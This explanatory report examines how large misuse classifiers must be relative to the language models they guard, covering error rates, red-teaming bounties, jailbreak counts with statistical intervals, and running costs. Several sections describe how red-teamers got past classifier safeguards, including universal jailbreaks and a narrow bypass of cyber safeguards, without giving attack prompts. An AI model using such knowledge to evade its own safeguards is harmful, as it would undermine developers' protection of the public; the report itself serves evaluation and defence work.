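# How large misuse classifiers need to be compared with the language models they guard

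## What is a misuse classifier, and how is its size measured?

A misuse classifier is a model that scores text on whether it helps with specified serious harms, such as building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. A high score triggers a block or a closer check. Developers run these classifiers alongside the guarded model, which is the large language model that answers the user in a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The classifiers are usually much smaller than the model they guard. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls them "smaller, automated AI systems".

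A misuse classifier has to process nearly all traffic, almost all of it harmless, so one as large as the guarded model would roughly double the computation behind each answer. A smaller classifier needs less computation, but it has also learned less and may fail to recognise a dangerous piece of chemistry that the guarded model handles easily. This report examines how small a classifier can be before such failures undermine its protection.

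### From request to answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a certain pesticide acts on the nervous system. Before the guarded model writes anything, an input classifier scores the request. It usually covers more than the words the user typed. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, for example, the checks extend to files, web search results, stored memory and whatever else the model reads, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which the input classifier is itself a language model with extra training. This classifier receives the whole input inside a fixed description of the task and must complete a sentence with a verdict. The score is the probability of the verdict "harmful".

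If the score is low, the guarded model starts to answer, and the user sees the text appear one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An output classifier scores the answer as it is written. The one built by Sharma and colleagues estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set limit. Timing matters because the user may already have read harmful text before the cut. On 10,000 answers to automated attack prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that their system blocked 96.7%, and that in 1.17% of the attempts harmful information appeared before the cut. Many publicly available classifiers cannot work this way because they judge only finished answers. The Chinese company Alibaba built a streaming version of its own classifier for that reason, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*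 (2025).

If no classifier flags the exchange, the user gets the whole answer. If one does, the system may block the request or send it to a less capable model. For instance, Opus 5 answers instead of Opus 5.5 when a question about virology or toxicology could serve both research and weapons.

An input classifier scores only the request, and an output classifier scores only the answer. An answer written in agreed code words can look harmless without the request, so an exchange classifier reads the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that first scores the request alone, then re-scores the conversation as each new batch of tokens arrives.

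All of these are external classifiers, meaning separate language models. An activation probe is much smaller. As the guarded model processes a token, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up into a score, without processing the text itself. Developers can also chain classifiers into a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and one that uses more checks only what the first flags. The share of traffic passed on is the escalation rate, which was about 10% in the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because its flags lead only to a second check.

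Developers also train the guarded model itself to refuse harmful requests, and these refusals are a separate layer that works without any classifier. Outside programmers can tell the two layers apart because, according to Anthropic's technical documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, while a classifier's intervention arrives as a special stop signal. Measuring what a classifier contributes requires testing the model with and without it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of research by Sharma and colleagues, reports one such comparison, in which trained refusals alone stopped 14% of the attack prompts, against over 95% with classifiers added.

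### Thresholds and error rates

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system acts. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags.

In an invented test, a classifier gives 100 harmful exchanges and 10,000 harmless ones scores between 0 and 1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and 200 of the harmless ones, so its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 2%. With the threshold at 0.9, the same classifier flags 70 and 10, so the rates are 70% and 0.1%. If it then screens a million exchanges a day, 20 of them harmful, the higher threshold catches 14 of the 20 and wrongly stops about 1,000 harmless exchanges, while the lower one catches 18 and wrongly stops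 about 20,000. Developers care a great deal about small false-positive rates because, at this volume, they still mean many harmless exchanges are stopped.

A true-positive rate alone can't show whether a classifier is good, because a classifier that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested against human attackers had a milder form of this problem, refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. To compare a small classifier with a large one, researchers set both to the same false-positive rate and measure how much harm each catches. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, compare their probe with external classifiers by setting each threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

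Comparisons of public classifiers often skip this step. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them with their default settings. The Llama Guard models let through 97–99% of the harmless prompts but flagged only 4.5–21.8% of the harmful ones. These rates combine the models' ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with the effect of the thresholds their makers chose.

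Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for borderline text, which users can count as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode). *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both modes on user requests using the F1 score, a figure out of 100 that combines the share of harmful text found with the share of flags that were correct. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 74.0 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. The 8-billion version scored 83.7 in loose mode. So on this test, changing how borderline text was counted moved the score about twice as much as making the model thirteen times larger.

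Even a fixed false-positive rate applies only to the kind of text it was measured on. The later classifiers of Sharma and colleagues, trained to detect help with chemical weapons, wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set written by specialists. A classifier that causes the general public little trouble may therefore seriously inconvenience chemists.

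### Three measures of relative size

The simplest measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Another is the computation it needs per token. A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. This rule leaves out a term that grows with the length of the text. Cunningham and colleagues use the rule to calculate that a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. They estimate that a probe that reads every layer of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 1/20,000 as many as the 4-billion-parameter model.

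The third measure is price per token, which is often the only one available to outsiders. Sharma and colleagues themselves used Anthropic's public prices to estimate what their classifiers cost.

The three can disagree. One reason is that many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and only that fraction counts in the 2N rule. For example, a hypothetical guarded model might have 400 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for any one token, while its classifier has 8 billion, all active.

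| Measure | Guarded model | Classifier | Classifier as a share of guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 8 billion | 2% |
| Operations per token | 80 billion | 16 billion | 20% |
| Price per million tokens read | $5.00 | $0.50 | 10% |

This classifier is a fiftieth, a tenth or a fifth of the size of the guarded model, depending on the measure. The price ratio is the least stable of the three, because prices also reflect profit margins and competition, and developers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

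The gap between parameters and computation is just as wide among real models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, with 22 billion active per token. The largest Qwen3Guard classifier has 3.4% as many parameters but does 36% as much computation per token.

Inference overhead, the compute used to run the classifiers as a percentage of the compute used to run the guarded model, differs from all of these ratios because it also depends on how many classifiers run, how much text each one reads, and whether a classifier writes anything before its verdict. Writing before the verdict can matter more than size. GuardReasoner-1B, a public classifier with 1 billion parameters, writes about 260 tokens of reasoning per case and took 425 milliseconds in tests by Liu and colleagues, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which gives its label without writing any reasoning, took 64 milliseconds.

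### The sizes in use

Several companies and institutes publish classifiers that anyone can download, usually called guard models or guardrails. Most have between 1 and 12 billion parameters, though some are smaller or larger. The sizes below come from the comparisons by Young and by Liu and colleagues, and from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

| Guard model | Developer | Parameters (billions) |
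|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4, 8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 1, 8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2, 9, 27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 and 3.3 | IBM | 5, 8 |
| WildGuard | Allen AI | 7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | 8 |

These models cover a wider range of content than the classifiers Anthropic trains against particular weapons. Qwen3Guard's categories, for example, range from violence and self-harm to copyright violation. A model large enough to spot insults may be too small to spot a disguised step in a chemical synthesis, so the table shows what sizes developers build but is little help in judging what size is needed to detect serious misuse.

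Anthropic has published only relative sizes for its own classifiers. The prototype of Sharma and colleagues was as large as the model it guarded, since both were Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their later version guarded Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the company's line of small models. Cunningham and colleagues guarded Claude Opus 4 with a classifier built from the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and used another classifier about a third of that one's size as the first stage of the cascade. Neither paper gives parameter counts, and most developers of leading commercial models don't publish them, so the true ratio between classifier and guarded model is often unknown outside the company. Even a known ratio would not fully show how the two models compare in capability, because Haiku 4.5 is newer than Opus 4, and a newer small model can match an older, larger one.

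### Attacks and tests

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past safeguards. Most jailbreaks work on only some questions. Anthropic's researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they need a method that reliably yields detailed and correct answers.

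Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to break a safeguard in order to measure its strength. In Anthropic's programmes, participants, some of whom are paid if they succeed, try to make a model answer eight or ten forbidden questions. An answer counts if it contains at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

An adaptive attack is one developed against the particular defence under test, by someone who can see what the system blocks and try again. A classifier's robustness is how well it keeps catching harmful exchanges designed to escape it, and a stored collection of old attacks measures this only in part. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers let through fewer of the recorded attacks than the prototype did, but they warn that the figures may not be fully representative because the red-teamers had aimed those attacks at the prototype.

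## Have small classifiers protected larger models in tests?

In published tests, small classifiers have made larger models much harder to misuse, although determined attackers have broken most of the systems that used them. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the classifiers, recruited the attackers and graded the answers. The table below combines the tests by Sharma and colleagues, a public demonstration Anthropic ran in February 2025, and the four systems Cunningham and colleagues compared in January 2026. In the last four rows, "universal" means one attack succeeded on all eight test questions.

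| Test | Classifier | Guarded model | Effort | Result | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 4,720 hours | no universal jailbreak | about 44% |
| Automated test | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10,000 generated prompts | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Public demonstration | size not stated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 3,700 hours | one universal jailbreak | not stated |
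| Last-generation system | Claude 3.5 Haiku for requests, a smaller model for answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, 4 of them universal | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | 2 high-risk vulnerabilities, 1 of them universal | 0.038% |
| Two-model cascade | a model a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, then Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | 5 high-risk vulnerabilities, none universal | 0.036% |
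| Probe cascade | activation probe, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 queries | 1 high-risk vulnerability, not universal | 0.050% |

### A classifier as large as the model it guards

Anthropic ran the bounty with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who find security flaws. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic offered each participant up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the programme they could also submit their answers, learn which ones had passed, and try again, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

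The 4,720 hours are an estimate from usage logs, adjusted using the hours that some participants reported, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine answered more than six of the ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, but none answered all ten. At full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all of their reports. One report looked universal at first, but it depended on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues say the best reports mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, so some high-scoring answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

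The 44% refusal rate makes it hard to treat this result as evidence for large classifiers. A system that refuses almost half of ordinary traffic is hard to get past, whatever its size. Measuring what the extra size contributed would require running the same bounty on a Haiku-sized classifier with the same refusal rate, and Anthropic has published no such test.

The nearest substitute for a direct test is a replay of old attacks. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts against several versions of the guarded model. About 16% succeeded against a version trained only to be helpful, and about 14% against the normal version with its trained refusals. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The researchers suggest the starting figure was so low because participants had already changed the meaning of many questions to get them past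 the classifiers. The later classifiers, developed with the same methods as the Haiku-based ones, let through even fewer attacks while refusing only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. This is some evidence that a smaller classifier can match a larger one, though the participants had not aimed their attacks at the later classifiers.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests of the smaller classifiers, using prompts about chemical weapons that combined known jailbreak techniques. They discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and no single technique worked on all ten questions. The researchers also held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, and the guarded system refused over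 95% of them.

The test makes the classifiers look more effective than they would be in use, for two reasons. First, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most prompts in their jailbreak collection, within set limits on false alarms, so the thresholds suit those prompts better than new ones. Second, the generated prompts were not revised after they failed, whereas a person would read the refusal and try something else.

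From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions on chemical weapons. Anthropic did not give the classifiers' size in its announcement, but Sharma and colleagues had trained the Haiku-based pair on the same subject. Almost 14,000 people tried the demonstration. Anthropic bases its main figures on the 339 who got past at least one question, who spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did so in the last two days, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal and another with one it judged borderline.

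Attackers had two advantages in the demonstration that they would not normally have. An automatic grader gave them immediate feedback on each answer, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, Anthropic could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed the weakness. Still, people with no inside access defeated the system within a week.

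The comparison with the bounty is very weak evidence in favor of the larger classifier. The Sonnet-sized one survived more hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, but the difference rests on one successful attack. If both systems had been equally hard to break per hour, a single universal jailbreak would still have turned up in the demonstration rather than the bounty about 44% of the time.

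### The four systems of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues counted more attacks because they set a lower threshold. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They divide the number of these attacks by the number of queries red-teamers sent, because some systems were attacked much more than others.

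The last-generation system, which follows the 2025 design with separate classifiers for requests and answers, had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions, and their inventors reported an average of 27 hours' work. A single exchange classifier, also built from Claude 3.5 Haiku but guarding the larger Opus 4, had two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. One was universal and took 100 hours to find. Anthropic says in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, that this change cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half.

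Red-teamers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the two-model cascade, which Cunningham and colleagues built to cut costs. This was almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. The last system used an activation probe for the first check instead. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours.

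Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak against either cascade. However, according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks against the two-model cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures only what its participants manage in the time they choose to spend, and these red-teamers were more capable attackers.

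The claim of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on how "universal" is defined. The attack on the probe cascade answered at least six of eight questions, which would make it universal in the usual sense of working on most questions. Cunningham and colleagues don't count it as universal because they require all eight when reporting results. The stricter test is reasonable if a person trying to make a weapon needs every step, but "no universal jailbreak" does not mean that no attack worked on most questions.

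### How much of the improvement could be chance?

The paper's rates of high-risk vulnerabilities are based on counts of 13, 2, 5 and 1, which are small enough to vary a lot by chance. The rates fall from 0.01871 per thousand queries to 0.00505, an apparent improvement of nearly fourfold. The paper's comparison table gives no margins of error, but readers can calculate them from the counts.

Suppose that every query has the same small chance of producing a high-risk vulnerability. The number found in a test then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. For the probe cascade, with one vulnerability found, the upper limit of a 95% interval is the expected number λ at which finding one or none would have a probability of only 2.5%:

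e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 5.57.

Dividing 5.57 by 198,000 queries gives about 28 per million. The lower limit is the expected number at which finding one or more would have a probability of 2.5%, which is 0.025, or about 0.1 per million. The same calculation for the other systems gives these intervals:

| System | Found | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
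| Last-generation system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-model cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates are the same, so each newer system also needs to be compared directly with the last-generation system. If the probe cascade and the last-generation system were equally easy to break, the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two would tend to be split in proportion to the queries each received. The probe cascade received 22% of those queries, so it would have one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time. The corresponding figure is 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the two-model cascade. Researchers usually require 5% or less before they call a difference established, so these counts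 don't show that any of the three newer systems is better than the old one.

Taken together, the newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million, compared with 18.7 per million for the old design. Luck alone would produce a gap this large in their favour about 4.5% of the time, and in either direction roughly twice as often. This is decent evidence that something in the newer designs helped, but it is weaker than it looks because nobody had announced this grouping before the results were in.

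The differences among the newer systems are too small to interpret. If the two cascades were equally easy to break, the probe cascade would still have had at most one vulnerability about half the time. So the counts don't suggest that replacing a small language model with a tiny probe in the first stage weakened the protection, but they also don't show that the probe cascade is the most robust of the four. More red-teaming would settle part of this. At its observed rate, the probe cascade would have had three or four vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and chance would rarely produce a gap between that and 13.

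These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Discoveries aren't independent when one skilled participant finds a weakness and submits several variants of it, and an expert's hundredth query tests a classifier better than a beginner's first. Cunningham and colleagues also left out the queries of users whom the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, to exclude people who were using the free access for other things. This is reasonable, but it makes the number of queries counted depend partly on how strict the classifier is.

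Time to discovery, the paper's other measure, doesn't rank the systems more clearly. The paper points out that the quickest high-risk vulnerability against the probe cascade took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest against any other system. But the probe cascade had only one such vulnerability, and a system with 13 has more chances of including a quick one. The order changes when the systems are compared by mean time, which was 33 hours for the two-model cascade and longer for the exchange classifier.

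### What else changed between the systems

Even with larger counts, the comparison could not isolate the effect of the classifier's size, because the guarded model also changed, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. The classifiers' underlying model changed too, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, when they became a cascade.

Anthropic also changed the rules of the bounty before it tested the two cascades:

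- It replaced four of the eight target questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading rubrics, to practise on.
- It raised the top reward to $35,000 and added a bonus for especially detailed answers.
- It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions.
- It stopped charging participants' queries against a limited credit.

Some of these changes probably helped the attackers, who had practice material and a larger prize. But the lower pay for incomplete attacks could have reduced the number of high-risk vulnerabilities reported. An attack that answers six questions counts as high-risk, but participants now have less reason to report it and more reason to keep working on the last two questions. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

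Cunningham and colleagues argue that changing the guarded model between the first two systems mattered little, because the earlier research had found that the classifier provides most of the protection. The replay of bounty prompts supports them, since trained refusals lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points and the classifiers lowered it by more than thirteen. However, the replay measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals, and later models may refuse better on their own. If they do, some of the protection attributed to the classifiers comes from the guarded model.

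The fairest comparisons are therefore between systems tested under the same rules. There are two such pairs, the last-generation system with the exchange classifier, and the two-model cascade with the probe cascade. In the first pair, the exchange classifier was built from the same small model but guarded a larger model and did no worse. It could also read requests and answers together. In the second pair, the first stage shrank by several orders of magnitude, again with no visible loss in performance. Both pairs also differ in ways other than size, so they don't isolate its effect.

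### Which refusal rate is the right comparison?

The refusal rates in the first table matter as much as the vulnerability counts. Anthropic says the probe cascade refused 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system, for which Sharma and colleagues measured a rate of 0.38% in 2025. The drop is about 32% when measured from the last-generation system in Cunningham and colleagues' table, which refused 0.073%. The other two systems in that table refused less than the probe cascade, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

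The 0.38% also differs from the other rates because it measures the increase in refusals that the classifiers caused. The increase was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic noted at the time that it was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of queries flagged while the probe cascade ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The other three rates come from the first week after each system went into service. All four are low enough that most users would never notice them. Whatever protection these small classifiers gave therefore did not come from refusing around half of all queries, which could explain the result of the 2025 bounty.

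### Tests from outside Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, for red-teaming various versions of the system as outside organisations. The paper gives no separate results for any of them. It has since passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but reviewers check the reasoning and the write-up and do not rerun the 1,700 hours of attacks.

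AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that finding them is getting harder. For questions about biological misuse, the expert time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. AISI has since reported a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and success against an OpenAI input classifier.

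These findings are for whole systems that combine trained refusals with classifiers, so they don't show how well a classifier of a particular size works alone. According to Davies, a model's capability is only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks, with an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. If that is right, a small classifier that a company has worked hard on may protect a model better than a large one it has neglected.

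The most capable guarded model with a public record is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with classifiers against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrow way past the cyber safeguards. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone.

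Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Using it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

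Part of that strength came from blocking requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic deliberately set the cyber classifiers with a wider margin than at any earlier launch, and the new classifier blocks more routine coding and debugging work than the old one. Fable 5 also started with a very broad biology classifier, which Anthropic later narrowed. Anthropic hasn't given a refusal rate or the size of the classifiers, so Fable 5 can't be placed in the table with the earlier systems.

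In this dispute, the government treated a narrow bypass as grounds for export controls, while Anthropic thought it was no reason to recall the model. Anthropic points out that there is no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is, and it has proposed four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The bounty counts don't measure the first criterion. A high-risk vulnerability is graded against the same model without its safeguards, so it counts the same even if the attacker could have got the answer from a weaker model that anyone can download.

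## What do classifiers add to the cost of running a model?

Sharma and colleagues estimate that their 2025 Haiku-based classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic puts the cost of its 2026 probe cascade at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Most of the drop came from no longer running a language model over every exchange. The percentage also fell because Opus 4 costs more to run than Sonnet, so the same classifier would add a smaller percentage to its cost.

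### Where the 23.7% comes from

Suppose a request has R tokens and the answer has A tokens. The guarded model reads the request and writes the answer. The input classifier reads the request and writes one token, its verdict. The output classifier reads the answer and writes nothing, because it produces its score directly as a number. If the guarded model costs r per token read and w per token written, and the classifiers cost r_c and w_c, then

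overhead = (r_c × (R + A) + w_c) ÷ (r × R + w × A)

Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The average request had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. They applied Anthropic's public prices to these averages but did not list them. The table below assumes $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, and $0.80 and $4 for Haiku.

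| Step | Tokens | Cost per exchange (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet reads the request | 19,323 | 5.797 |
| Sonnet writes the answer | 607 | 0.911 |
| Haiku reads the request and writes its verdict | 19,324 | 1.546 |
| Haiku reads the answer | 607 | 0.049 |

The guarded model costs 6.708 cents per exchange and the classifiers cost 1.595 cents, or 23.78% as much. This matches the published 23.7% if the researchers dropped the last digit instead of rounding it. Haiku prices of $1 and $5 would give 29.7%, so they almost certainly used the lower prices.

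The same formula gives the overhead for other pairings. Sharma and colleagues also tested untrained classifiers, which were copies of Sonnet given written instructions. Some of these wrote out their reasoning before deciding, using an average of 233 tokens for each request and 250 for each answer. The table shows the results for both kinds of classifier.

| Classifier | Guarded model | Overhead |
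|---|---|---|
| Haiku | a model with five times Sonnet's prices | 4.8% |
| Haiku | Sonnet | 23.8% |
| Haiku, reasoning in words first | Sonnet | 26.6% |
| Sonnet | Sonnet | 89.2% |
| Sonnet, reasoning in words first | Sonnet | 99.9% |

The first row matters most for choosing a classifier's size. If a company keeps the same classifier while its best model becomes five times as expensive to run, the overhead as a share of the model's cost falls to a fifth of what it was. The last row is close to the doubling of cost expected from a classifier as large as the model it guards.

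### Why long requests dominate the bill

In the Claude.ai sample, the average request was 32 times as long as the average answer, probably because a request includes the earlier conversation and any attached files. The input classifier therefore accounts for 97% of the two classifiers' combined cost. Making the output classifier free would lower the overhead by less than one percentage point.

Classifiers add a much smaller percentage to the cost when a short question gets a long answer. The guarded model has to write the answer, but the classifier only reads it, which costs less per token. If the request has 500 tokens and the answer 2,000, the same two classifiers add only 6.4%. With Haiku guarding Sonnet at these prices, the overhead can range from about 5%, when nearly all the tokens are in answers, to about 27%, when nearly all are in requests. The published 23.7% is near the top of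 that range because Claude's users sent requests that were much longer, in total, than the answers.

Reasoning in words also adds more to the overhead when the request is short. It would raise a Haiku classifier's overhead by about three percentage points on the average Claude.ai exchange, but would nearly double it, from 6.4% to 12.5%, on the exchange with the short question.

Written instructions are another cost that depends on length. A developer who has not trained a classifier can give a small general-purpose model a description of what to block, and Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* recommends Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for this because it is fast and inexpensive. But if the instructions are 1,000 tokens long and the user's message is 100, the model processes eleven times as much text as the user wrote. The provider can avoid most of this extra work by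 caching, which means processing the instructions once and reusing the stored results for every message. Sharma and colleagues assume this caching in all their estimates.

### Price is a rough guide to computation

Overhead measured in arithmetic operations differs from overhead measured by price, even when a model guards itself. A model needs about as many operations to read a token as to write one, and the guarded model and its classifiers each process the whole exchange once. The overhead in operations is therefore the ratio of the classifiers' active parameters to the guarded model's. When Sonnet guards Sonnet, the overhead is 100% in operations and 89% by price.

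The gap arises because writing uses hardware less efficiently than reading. A model can read thousands of tokens at once but must write them one at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the whole model. Companies charge more for writing partly for this reason, so prices reflect a difference in hardware use that a count of operations misses, although profit margins distort them.

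Sharma and colleagues made another simplification that probably matters more. They priced the output classifier as if it read each finished answer once, whereas in service it scores the answer while the guarded model is still writing. The later paper by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that this is expensive. Their exchange classifier used Haiku for both requests and answers, and cost 50% more to run than the last-generation system, which used Haiku for requests and a smaller model for answers. Let I be the cost of Haiku scoring the requests, s the cost of the smaller model scoring the answers, and H the cost of Haiku scoring the answers. Then

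I + H = 1.5 × (I + s), so H = 0.5 × I + 1.5 × s.

Scoring the answers with Haiku cost at least half as much as scoring the requests. Based on token counts from Claude.ai, it should have cost about 3% as much. Longer answers in the later traffic may explain part of the difference. The rest may come from running the classifier repeatedly on small batches of new tokens, which uses the hardware less efficiently than processing a long text in one pass. The 23.7% figure is therefore better read as an estimate of the classifiers' cost under efficient conditions than as a measured cost.

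### How long the user waits

Even an input classifier that adds little cost can make a chatbot feel slow if the system waits for its result before showing the first word. The system can avoid this delay by starting the classifier and the guarded model together and discarding the answer if the classifier flags the request. This wastes little computation because almost all requests are harmless.

An output classifier causes a longer delay if it can judge only finished answers, because the user sees nothing until the guarded model has finished writing and the classifier has read the whole answer. *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports that Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard adds roughly 480 milliseconds per answer when used this way. Liu and colleagues measured 64 milliseconds for the same model. The difference is probably due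 to the hardware, the length of the texts and how many inputs each team processed at once, so only times from the same study are worth comparing.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3Guard took 33 milliseconds with 0.6 billion parameters, 54 with 4 billion and 64 with 8 billion. The largest version has about thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest but took only about twice as long. Saving computation is therefore a stronger reason than speed for choosing a very small classifier.

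Caching makes it practical to score an answer as it appears. Suppose an exchange classifier checks the average Claude.ai exchange once before the answer begins and again after every 50 tokens. If it started from the beginning each time, it would process about 275,000 tokens. Storing its activations from the text it has already read reduces this to about 19,900, because it processes each token only once. Cunningham and colleagues say their exchange classifier depends on this kind of caching, and the 2025 output classifier did too.

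In a long conversation, the guarded model also reuses its work on earlier messages. Suppose 90% of each request is old text, and reusing stored work costs a tenth as much as reading the text again. Haiku then adds 17% to the cost of Sonnet if both models reuse their work, but 79% if only Sonnet does. A small classifier that caches poorly can therefore cost more than a much larger one that caches well.

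### The cost of reasoning before a verdict

Having a classifier reason in words increases delay far more than cost, because the user has to wait while it writes its reasoning one token at a time. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GuardReasoner-8B took 792 milliseconds per case.

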